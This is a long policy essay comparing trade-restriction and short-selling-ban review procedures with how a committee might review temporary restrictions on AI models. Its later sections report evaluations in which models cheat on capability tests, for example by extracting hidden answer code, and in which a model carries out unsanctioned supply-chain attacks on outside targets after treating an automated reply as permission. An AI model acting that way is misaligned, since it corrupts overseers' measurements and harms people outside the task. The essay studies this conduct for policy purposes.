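Developing countries have continued to object to the procedure. In October 1999 India sent the General Council proposals on the balance-of-payments provisions. In November 2026 a group of 90 developing countries asked for simpler procedural requirements, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). A finance ministry with a small staff may struggle to write the required papers in the middle of a crisis. A small AI company would have the same difficulty if it had to answer a committee's questions while repairing its model.

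### One country, four answers

India's four tests disagreed because they measured protection against different dangers. An invented country shows how large the disagreement can be.

Suppose the country has $20 billion in reserves. It imports $48 billion of goods and services a year and exports $40 billion. It must repay $25 billion of foreign debt within twelve months and has $30 billion of other foreign liabilities, such as longer-term loans and foreign-owned shares. Its people and companies hold $80 billion in cash and bank deposits, which economists call broad money.

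Under the oldest rule of thumb, reserves should cover three months of imports. This country imports $4 billion a month, so it needs $12 billion, and it has $20 billion. But investors and lenders can drain reserves much faster than spending on imports can. A newer rule therefore requires enough reserves to repay all foreign debt due within a year, in case lenders refuse to renew any of it. The country has $25 billion of such debt, so it is $5 billion short.

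The IMF's composite measure combines several ways a country can lose money. For a country with a freely floating currency, the IMF adds 5% of exports, 5% of broad money, 30% of short-term debt and 15% of other liabilities. For this country, those amounts are $2 billion, $4 billion, $7.5 billion and $4.5 billion, or $18 billion in all. The IMF generally regards reserves of between 100% and 150% of the total as adequate, and this country's reserves are 111%.

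If the country has a fixed exchange rate, it needs more reserves to defend it, so the IMF counts 10% of exports, 10% of broad money, 30% of short-term debt and 20% of other liabilities. The total rises to $25.5 billion, and the same reserves cover only 78% of it.

| Test | Reserves needed | Result with $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of imports | $12 billion | Pass |
| Foreign debt due within a year | $25 billion | Fail |
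| IMF composite, floating currency | $18 billion | Pass |
| IMF composite, fixed exchange rate | $25.5 billion | Fail |

A government that wanted to keep its import limits would cite the debt rule and its trading partners would cite the import rule, both truthfully. The Committee would have to ask which danger the country faced, because a country with few foreign lenders but a large import bill for food and fuel might well need a different test from one that borrows heavily. The percentages in the composite measure are also judgements, based on past crises.

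Still, the two sides would be arguing about a few known figures. Both would accept that the country had $20 billion, and each could work out exactly how much more would satisfy the other.

### The American surcharge of 2026

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. Hours later he signed a proclamation imposing a 10% surcharge on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Anadolu Agency's *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next* (2026). Section 122 covers serious balance-of-payments deficits and other payments problems. It caps the surcharge at 15% and limits it to 150 days unless Congress votes to extend it. Trump was the first president to use it in the 52 years since Congress passed it, according to Glick's *New U.S. Tariffs Replace Expiring Section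 122 Tariffs* (2026).

The surcharge took effect on 24 February. The United States notified the Committee, citing "fundamental international payment problems", and several members requested consultations. According to the WTO (2026), the Committee held these on 5 May, ten weeks after the surcharge began, when it had 80 days left.

Members discussed the American balance of payments and whether the surcharge was necessary and well designed. The timing of the surcharge suggests that the administration wanted to replace the tariffs it had just lost, and that the payments problem was at most part of the reason. The 1994 rules allow such measures only to control the general level of imports, but the United States exempted qualifying goods from Canada and Mexico, two of its largest suppliers.

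The reserves test also fits the United States badly. The country pays for most of its imports in its own currency, so it is in little danger of running out of the means to pay. An American official could point to a large and persistent deficit, which matters under Section 122, and still have trouble showing the serious decline in reserves that Article XII requires. The IMF had to advise on this even though the United States is its largest shareholder. The WTO's note on the outcome does not give the IMF's assessment, so outsiders can't tell from it how frank the IMF was.

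The US Court of International Trade ruled against the surcharge on 7 May by two votes to one. The government appealed, and the surcharge was still in force at the start of July. Congress did not extend it. It expired at 12:01 am on 24 July, according to Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026).

New tariffs replaced it at once. WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reported them the evening before. They added up to 10% or 12.5% to the cost of goods from 60 economies that supply more than 99% of American imports, with exceptions for many products. The new legal ground was that these economies had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. Many importers' tariff bills would therefore have hardly changed after 24 July.

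The Committee resumed its consultations on 2 October. Members noted that the surcharge had ended, which closed the matter, and they provisionally adopted their report on 12 October for the General Council to review. The WTO's note does not state whether they thought the United States had been justified in imposing the surcharge. That question deserved an answer even after the surcharge expired, if only to guide the next president who considers using Section 122.

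### What an AI committee could copy

The experiences of India and the United States strongly support setting a fixed end date. India's restrictions had none, so its government could keep them by refusing to agree. The American surcharge had one and expired when Congress did not extend it. If an AI order had an expiry date, the ministry would likewise have to show that the danger remained before the order could be extended.

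Deadlines for reviewing AI restrictions would have to be much shorter than in trade. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11, so a committee with four months to hold its first meeting would have missed both.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, accepts that the WTO is not an AI regulator but suggests that its regular reviews of members' trade policies could examine whether export controls on AI technology are targeted, proportionate and limited in time. The WTO reviews the largest traders only about every three years, so temporary restrictions would usually have ended long before a review.

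The rules should also prevent officials from evading a fixed expiry date by issuing a new order. If the Commerce Department's order had lapsed after 30 days, the department could have issued another the next morning under a different law. The committee's rules could treat any new restriction on the same model within, say, six months as a renewal, whatever its legal basis. Officials would then have to justify it with fresh evidence. They should still be able to act on a new danger if they can show that it is new.

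The separate fact-finder is also worth copying. The IMF gave essentially the same answer about India to the Committee in January and June 1997 and then to the panel, and it had no farmers or exporters of its own to protect. An AI committee could ask its advisers the kind of question the panel asked the IMF: how often do attackers get past the new filter on a given date, and what rate would make the model too dangerous to restore? The committee might reject the advisers' threshold, but it would have to explain why.

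But the adviser should keep to its own subject. The IMF also said that India did not need quantitative restrictions to manage its balance of payments, which nearly answered the legal question for the panel. A testing laboratory gives evidence when it reports a filter's failure rate, but if it adds that the government should lift the order, it has started to do the committee's work, and people who dislike the result will start to doubt its measurements.

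The duty to relax restrictions as conditions improve would suit AI particularly well, because a company can restore access in stages. The Commerce Department, for example, let approved organisations use Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the remaining controls. Under a standing duty, the department would have had to consider that step as soon as it knew enough to take it. The panel in the India case observed that a country which relaxes its restrictions in proportion to its recovery should have only a small part left to remove at the end. A smaller final step is also less frightening for the official who has to approve it.

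An AI committee would have no measure comparable to a country's reserves. India and its critics disagreed about whether $25.1 billion was enough, but both sides used dollar figures, so they could calculate how far apart they were. If a ministry and a company disagree about whether a model is too good at breaking into computers, they may not agree on what to measure.

AI also has no adviser like the IMF. Countries that join the IMF must give it figures on their reserves, trade and payments, and its economists examine most members' finances every year or so, even when those countries are doing well. When the panel wrote to the IMF about India, the IMF already had years of data and could compare India with other countries. METR and Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI after the damage was done and had only about three weeks. An adviser in that position has to ask the restricted company for the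 evidence needed to assess its model.

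## How financial regulators review temporary market bans

When a European country bans a kind of trading in an emergency, an EU agency has 24 hours to publish an opinion on the ban, whereas a trade committee has four months to begin examining an import restriction. The agency can work that fast partly because regulators already collect much of the evidence every day. Economists have also used price records for thousands of restricted and unrestricted shares to work out what the bans cost.

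### Why regulators ban short selling

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later to return to the lender, keeping the difference if the price has fallen. Oman Observer's *Germany bans speculative attacks on Wirecard stock* describes the practice as a bet on falling prices.

In a crisis, regulators fear that short sales will push a share price down and frighten other investors into selling, which would push it down further. Banks are especially exposed because their lenders and depositors watch the share price and may withdraw their money. But short sellers also have a strong reason to look for bad news that a company is hiding. A ban stops the well-informed short sellers along with the rest, and a regulator may have no way to tell them apart when it imposes the ban.

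The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan adopted temporary bans in autumn 2008, according to Monteverdi (2016). The EU agreed on common rules in 2012.

### The European procedure

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 236/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) lets national regulators impose a short ban with a numerical trigger and a longer ban without one.

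Under Article 23, if a heavily traded share falls by 10% or more in a day, the national regulator must consider restricting short sales of it, but still judges whether a restriction is appropriate. Any restriction ends with the next trading day. The regulator can extend it by up to two more days only if the price has fallen at least another 5% by then.

A longer ban, under Article 20, requires "adverse events or developments" that seriously threaten financial stability or market confidence. The ban must also be necessary, and its harm to the market must not be disproportionate to its benefits. The regulator notifies the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU agency that coordinates national market regulators, and sends its evidence, normally at least 24 hours before the ban begins. It can give less notice in exceptional circumstances.

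ESMA must then publish an opinion within 24 hours, stating whether the threat exists, whether the ban is an appropriate and proportionate response, and whether its proposed length is justified. The company in the water-utility case would have welcomed an outside answer to any of these questions the day after the order.

The opinion isn't binding. A regulator that acts against it must publish a full explanation within 24 hours, and ESMA must consider using its own emergency power instead. The regulator also has to publish a notice giving the ban's duration, reasons and supporting evidence. Under the European Union's 2014 consolidated text, a ban lasts at most three months and expires automatically unless the regulator renews it. The regulator can renew it any number of times, but must go back to ESMA each time.

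Article 28 lets ESMA itself ban short selling or require traders to report their positions, and its measures override national ones. ESMA may do this only if a threat crosses borders and national regulators have failed to deal with it adequately. It must first consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system. ESMA's measures expire after three months unless it renews them. ESMA's online copy of Article 28 still had the 2012 wording in May 2026.

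A national ban gets an opinion from a body that didn't impose it. ESMA's own measures lack this important protection because ESMA reviews them itself.

### One emergency measure, three renewals

On 16 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, ESMA used Article 28 to lower the threshold at which traders had to report short positions to their national regulator. For three months, they had to report a net short position in a company, meaning their bets against it minus their holdings in it, when it reached 0.1% of the company's share capital instead of 0.2%. ESMA (2020) cited a fall of about 30% in European share prices since 20 February and argued that regulators could not see enough of the smaller positions. It described the change as a preliminary step that would help regulators judge whether they needed stronger measures.

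Spain, Italy, France, Belgium, Greece and Austria went further, banning new or larger short positions on 17 and 18 March. All six bans ended on 18 May, Italy's a month earlier than planned. The reporting rule, which affected hardly anyone, lasted a year.

By the first renewal, in June 2020, the main index of large eurozone companies was about 13% below its February level, having recovered more than half its loss. In deciding to renew, ESMA also considered volatility, the cost of insuring companies' debts, and the short positions that only the new threshold revealed. Another reason for renewing was that the six national bans had just ended, and regulators wanted to see whether short positions would build up again. An AI committee could relax a restriction similarly, by restoring a model while requiring the company to report suspicious use.

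ESMA renewed the rule again in September and December. The December renewal was harder to justify because the same index had risen 9.9% in less than four weeks on news of vaccines, and stood 8% below its February level. In its December 2020 decision, ESMA acknowledged the recovery but pointed out that bank shares were still 22% down, that other regions' markets had done better, and that prices might no longer reflect the real economy, in which case the rebound might not last.

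A reviewer who accepts that argument can renew a restriction because prices have fallen or because they have risen too fast. ESMA had some grounds for its decision, since the second wave of infections it had warned about had arrived and a reporting duty is a light burden. But the same reasoning could have kept a full ban in place almost indefinitely. An AI regulator could reason the same way, treating a month with few incidents as a sign that attackers were saving their best techniques.

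Still, in March 2021 ESMA let the rule lapse. Growth forecasts had improved, share indices were close to their old levels and short positions were shrinking, according to Finadium's *ESMA relaxes short selling reporting from 0.1% to 0.2% of shares traded*. *Reporting threshold for net short positions returns to 0.2%* (2021), a notice from the Finnish regulator FIN-FSA, says ESMA no longer considered the situation an emergency under the regulation's definition.

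ESMA had found the extra reports useful, and in May 2021 it recommended a permanent threshold of 0.1%. The Commission agreed, and the change applied from 31 January 2022, according to ESMA's *How to report the NSPs under the new reporting threshold of 0.1%* (2022). The temporary measure had lapsed ten months earlier, so the old threshold applied in the meantime, and ESMA had to argue for the new one as an ordinary rule, without an emergency to support its case. By contrast, new tariffs replaced the American import surcharge of 2026 overnight.

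### Why an agency may hold emergency powers

In 2012, the United Kingdom asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down Article 28, arguing that the article gave ESMA very broad political discretion. The Court had held in *Meroni* (1958) that lawmakers may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not broad discretion, because nobody would be properly answerable for how an agency used it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the challenge on 22 January 2014. Its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) relied on the limits Article 28 places on ESMA's power, including the three-month review, which means that ESMA's measures can only be temporary. The Court also noted that ESMA must weigh the damage a measure could do to the market, and that the Commission can specify the criteria in more detail.

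These limits matter because a judge can check each one. A judge may not know whether a market is about to collapse but can find out whether ESMA consulted the board, gave reasons and reviewed the measure on time. The Court also accepted that the subject called for "specific technical and professional expertise", as quoted in European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014).

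Article 28 sets no numerical conditions. A "threat to the orderly functioning and integrity of financial markets" is about as vague as a serious danger from an AI model, yet the Court found the power precise enough. An EU agency with the power to halt AI models could therefore probably act lawfully without an agreed measure of AI risk, but it would need one to make the right decision more often.

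Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling reaches. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* criticises the judgment as brief and says it did not fully engage with the arguments of the Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014), from the chambers whose barristers argued the British case, observes that to uphold the power, the Court had to stress how narrow it was. The ruling therefore offers little support for letting an agency stop any AI model it considers unsafe, with no time limit.

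### The Wirecard ban

Wirecard, a German payments company, was one of the 30 companies in the country's leading share index. In early 2019 the *Financial Times* published a series of reports alleging fraud at Wirecard's Singapore unit. The company denied wrongdoing, and the German regulator, BaFin, said it was investigating whether anyone had manipulated trading in Wirecard's shares, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019).

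Wirecard's share price fell from €167 to €99.90 in two weeks, FinTech Global reported. Short selling had grown quickly. *Germany's BaFin bans Wirecard short positions, cites negative reports* gives figures from the data company IHS Markit for shares out on loan, a rough guide to short positions. Shares on loan rose from 3.5% of Wirecard's shares at the start of February to 12.8% in the middle of the month.

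BaFin notified ESMA on Sunday 17 February and, at six the next morning, banned anyone from opening or increasing a net short position in Wirecard until 18 April. In its order, BaFin warned that growing short positions could send the price into a further downward spiral and damage confidence in the German market. Nikolova (2019) reported that day, in *ESMA agrees with German regulator to introduce short selling ban on Wirecard*, that ESMA had found a serious threat to market confidence in Germany and considered the ban appropriate and proportionate.

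The authorities' two-month ban on new short positions in Wirecard expired on schedule. The short sellers were proved right about the company in June 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion it had counted as cash probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency within days.

ESMA could not reasonably have been expected to uncover the fraud in a day. Wirecard's auditors had approved its accounts for years. KPMG, which Wirecard hired in October 2019 for a special audit, could not verify much of the reported business after about six months of work. A team at ESMA could, however, confirm on a Sunday that the share price had fallen and short positions had risen.

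But in a fast review, the reviewers could have seen that these figures fitted two explanations. Either the newspaper reports were false and short sellers were dragging down a sound company, or the reports were true and the share price was falling for good reason. In the second case, the ban would protect a fraudulent company from its critics and suggest to small investors that the regulator was on its side. The reviewers knew about the reports and knew that nobody had established whether they were true. They could have approved two weeks instead of two months and asked BaFin to report back on what it had learned about the Singapore unit. Or they could have said that one company's troubles, however dramatic, didn't threaten confidence in the whole German market.

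ESMA was also less independent of BaFin than it looks. According to ESMA (2019), its Board of Supervisors adopted the opinion, and the board's voting members are the national regulators, including BaFin. A regulator may hesitate to criticise another's emergency ban because it could later need that regulator's support. I can't show that this influenced the Wirecard opinion, but the risk is a reason to keep members of an AI committee from reviewing one another's orders.

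After the collapse, ESMA opened an inquiry into German supervision. The inquiry left out the short-selling ban, according to Kingsmen International Group's *ESMA investigation of BaFin neglects short selling ban* (2020). A thorough inquiry would have had to examine ESMA's own opinion, so someone else should have conducted it. The 2012 regulation allows ESMA to hold inquiries into short selling but doesn't require anyone to review a ban once it has ended.

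The Wirecard ban silenced the people with the strongest incentive to test the company's claims. An AI restriction can do the same if it cuts off every outside user of a model, including the independent researchers who could find out whether the danger was exaggerated or whether the company's new filter works. A committee should usually exempt these researchers on the first day, under suitable security.

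### What economists learned from the 2008 ban

The American ban of 2008 was much broader. On 18 September, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used its emergency powers to ban most short sales of about 800 financial stocks. Stock exchanges then added more companies, bringing the total to nearly 1,000.

The law limited such an order to ten business days unless the SEC found that the emergency continued, and to 30 calendar days in any case. The SEC extended the ban once, until three business days after the government's bank rescue became law. Congress was still debating the rescue at the time. President Bush signed it on 3 October, and the ban ended on 8 October, after 14 trading days. Anyone could check whether the condition for ending the ban had been met, but it depended on when politicians acted, not on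 how the market was behaving.

In *Shackling Short Sellers* (2013), Boehmer, Jones and Zhang measured the effects of a short-selling ban by pairing each banned stock with a similar one that investors could still short. They matched the pairs on exchange, company size, trading volume and whether traders could buy options on the stock. Then they compared how the two groups changed when the ban began.

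Suppose that buying a bank's shares and selling them straight away cost investors 10 cents per $100 before the ban and 40 cents during it. For the matched company, which the ban did not cover, the cost rose from 10 cents to 20. The crisis made trading more expensive everywhere, so it probably explains 10 cents of the bank's 30-cent increase. The other 20 cents are the estimated effect of the ban.

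The ban cut short selling of the largest stocks it covered by about 77%, but those stocks also became markedly more expensive to trade and their prices more volatile within the day. The study found little effect among the smaller half of companies.

It is harder to say whether the ban held prices up. Bank shares jumped when it began, but the government's rescue plan, which helped the same companies, was announced at almost the same time. Stocks that exchanges later added to the ban, without similar good news, showed no comparable jump. This suggests that the rescue plan caused most of the initial rise.

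*Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) compared countries as well as companies, using daily data on more than 16,000 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Governments had imposed and lifted their bans on different dates, and some had covered only financial companies while others covered the whole market, so a single piece of news was less likely to have produced the result. The paper found that bans made shares harder to trade and made prices slower to reflect new information, especially in falling markets. The bans did not support prices, except possibly those of American financial stocks, where the effect of the ban is again hard to separate from that of the rescue plan.

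The two studies agree on the main point, that the bans made trading worse, but disagree about which companies suffered most. Beber and Pagano found the worst damage to trading among small companies, while Boehmer and his colleagues found it among large ones. They studied different markets, and American short sellers may have had little interest in small banks. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman at the time, said at the end of 2008 that, knowing what it knew by then, the agency would not impose its ban again.

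Neither study can rule out that the ban prevented a disaster, such as the failure of another large bank. Economists can estimate fairly well what a ban cost, but its main intended benefit is to prevent such failures, and a prevented failure doesn't appear in the data.

### Whether AI restrictions allow the same comparison

At least one AI restriction has allowed a comparison between places with and without a ban. When Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in 2023, the rest of Europe kept access. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around online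 blocks also increased.

The recovery could mean that Italians found they could manage without ChatGPT, or that they kept using it by getting around the ban. The ban would have done little harm in either case, but in the second it would also have achieved fairly little. A committee would want to know which explanation was right before renewing any restriction.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models is harder to study because it ended in a worldwide shutdown, which left no customers with Fable 5 to serve as a comparison group. A researcher could compare companies that relied on Fable 5 with similar companies that used a rival's model, but some Fable 5 users will have switched to the rival within days, and the extra load may have slowed the rival's service. There is also only one restricted model to study, whereas the SEC's ban covered nearly 1,000 stocks.

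A committee could do better by planning the comparison before it lifts a restriction. Suppose 2,000 low-risk customers qualify for early access to the model in the water-utility case. The committee could restore access for 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and make the others wait two weeks. Comparing the groups would show how much the shutdown was hurting ordinary users and how often the new filter blocked harmless requests. Customers made to wait would complain, with some reason, though all 2,000 would otherwise have waited.

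The lottery would reveal almost nothing about the danger. If one customer in 100,000 would use the model for a serious attack in a given month, the chance of seeing an attack among 1,000 customers is about 1% in a month and lower in two weeks. There would almost certainly be no attacks in either group, even though a full release to ten million customers would lead to about 100 a month.

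## Why AI risk has no fixed metric

A trade committee can measure a country's reserves in dollars, but a committee reviewing an AI restriction would have to agree on what to measure before it could debate a threshold. Legislators, companies and researchers have proposed using training compute, test scores, company risk levels, incident counts and estimated probabilities of catastrophe. Each has some use, but a committee that based its decision on only one of them would often decide wrongly.

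A good metric would rise and fall with the danger a model poses. Different assessors would get the same result. It would be hard to game for both the company and the model, which can now cheat on a test without the company's help. Governments and companies would have agreed in advance on the level at which to act.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 25,000 chips would take about four months to perform that many. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, though a company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

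Assessors should agree more closely on training compute than on any other candidate metric. Engineers can calculate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and a company knows before it starts training whether it will cross the threshold. A company can game the metric, for example by training a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. A law can include rules for counting such cases.

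Training compute tracks danger less well, and the link weakens as methods improve. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not stop progress even if governments set it below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep making models more capable. If, for illustration, better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, far below both legal thresholds. Legislators could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would then have to supervise more and more developers.

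A model can also do more after training if its user runs it with more computing power, which training compute doesn't measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing power during a test changes its measured capability and how fast the leading models appear to improve.

Training compute can help legislators decide which models to watch, but it can't help a review committee decide when to lift a restriction, because nothing a company does to make a finished model safer lowers the compute used to train it. A compute rule would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, since they share one underlying model, and the new filter that helped bring Fable 5 back would not have lowered its training compute.

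### Scores on capability tests

A test score at least concerns what a model can do. One example is METR's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can run.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

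| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each treatment has some merit. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so METR's standard method makes sense for measuring programming skill. But finding a hole in a test environment is also a skill, and an important one if the committee is worried about break-ins. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, although it sounds like a neutral choice. The suite had few long tasks to begin with: according to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

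If a law had restricted models with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would have been well under the limit by one method and far over it by the others. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still used other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was reasonable, but it was an expert judgement made after METR had found that its main measure didn't work.

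Other models have the same problem as Sol. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating attempted it in some of its hacking tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. AISI treats such figures as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff now check test records by hand before publishing capability results, which is slow. A central bank's statisticians have many measurement problems, but they don't have to check whether the thing they are measuring has tampered with the result.

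#### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

Tests run honestly can also give different results. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based puzzle games without instructions to test how well a model works out an unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can carry over between steps. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other.

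The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none in the harness that used OpenAI's features, 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also admits that its own launch coverage, like much of the press, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

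ARC Prize argues that one harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other measures how well a model performs with its maker's own tools. A committee would usually care more about the second measurement, since customers and attackers can use those tools too. But relying on it would make it harder to treat competing companies alike.

A review committee should also expect companies to change their minds about which test setup is fair. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in effect that the official setup made its model look worse than it was. If a score above 80% led to a restriction, the company would have a strong reason to defend the official setup instead. Neither setup's score measures danger, because the ability to master unfamiliar games quickly would help both someone breaking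 into computer systems and a firm planning its deliveries.

#### Tests wear out

Hacking tests measure the danger more directly, but they don't stay useful for long. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently.

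AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once for about $50 of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A legal threshold based on Zero Energy would have clearly separated Sol from Astra, but it would soon have stopped distinguishing between leading models. AISI also says the results are only a lower bound on what these models can do.

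### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Unlike most candidate metrics, those used by OpenAI and Anthropic include levels at which the companies promise to act. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, which apply to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new ones.

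OpenAI formally tracks a risk only if it is measurable, among other conditions. This is sensible for a company planning its tests, but it leaves out dangers that nobody can yet measure well. In 2025 OpenAI put the risks of models undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests into a separate research category, and a committee would worry a good deal about both.

The definitions also require judgement. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical because in testing it could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against well-defended targets. For Astra, OpenAI used a more cautious standard. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that based on test results and expert assessments it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, and it later concluded that Astra had. Tests may fail to show that a model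 has a capability without ruling it out, so a committee would need to know which standard applied before comparing the two decisions.

Outside testing of Astra gave more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had missed, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level, "Elite". The later Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's caution, although somebody could have read Irregular's results as a reason to keep Astra below Critical.

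For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, and neither corresponds exactly to OpenAI's High or Critical. Roughly, CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 concerns helping to make new ones that could do far more damage. A committee reviewing one model from each company would receive two classifications and have no way to convert one into the other.

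Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release either. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High for self-improvement, and released it with stronger safeguards. The framework requires those safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means here, a judgment that would make up much of a committee's work.

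### Which version of the model to judge

In September 2026 AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether OpenAI's models would attack people who had nothing to do with the task. The researchers looked for attempts at a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people build on. They put the models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model faced a difficult hacking exercise with a specified target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk.

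According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off Astra's hacking classifiers.

OpenAI reached the opposite ranking with a test it built after the Hugging Face attack. The test measured whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the permitted target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while Astra never did. AISI's and OpenAI's results can both be right, because the tests put the models in different situations and AISI deliberately wrote scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out. But a committee that received only one of the results would form a confident and misleading view of which model behaves better.

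Small changes to AISI's test also had large effects. In the ten scenarios where early testing had produced the most misconduct, Astra attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra did so in 4 of 49 runs. This drop was proportionally larger than the difference between Astra and Sol in the main test.

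In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A human supervisor who answered no might have prevented many of the attacks. Souly and colleagues also warn that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation, but they still found its conduct concerning. Many runs ended before the model could finish an attack, so the rates could have been higher with more time.

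AISI has a good reason to switch off the classifiers. OpenAI explains that this lets the institute measure a model's underlying capability, which a filter would hide. OpenAI also reasonably objects that its customers get a different version. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

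The defences in Zero Energy weren't fully realistic either. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the differences from a real network: no human defenders watched it, the builders had turned off one of Windows' main protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results describe an unfiltered model attacking a network with no human defenders, a situation that some attackers may manage to create but most will not.

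A committee should judge the version of the AI model that people would have if it lifted the restriction, and how likely they are to be able to remove the model's protections. For a product that runs on the company's servers, this means judging the model with its filters on while skilled people try to get past them. If the company wants to publish the model's weights, the committee should judge the unfiltered model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the filters. For use inside the company, the version to judge depends on which filters the company's own engineers work with.

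The unfiltered result still matters for a filtered product because it shows how much depends on the filter. If safeguards stopped a hypothetical 99% of attacks, a model that attacks in 29.2% of runs would still get an attack through in about 0.3% of them. Across a million tasks as likely to prompt an attack as AISI's, nearly 3,000 attacks would get through, compared with about 630 for a model that attacks in 6.3% of runs.

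### Counting incidents

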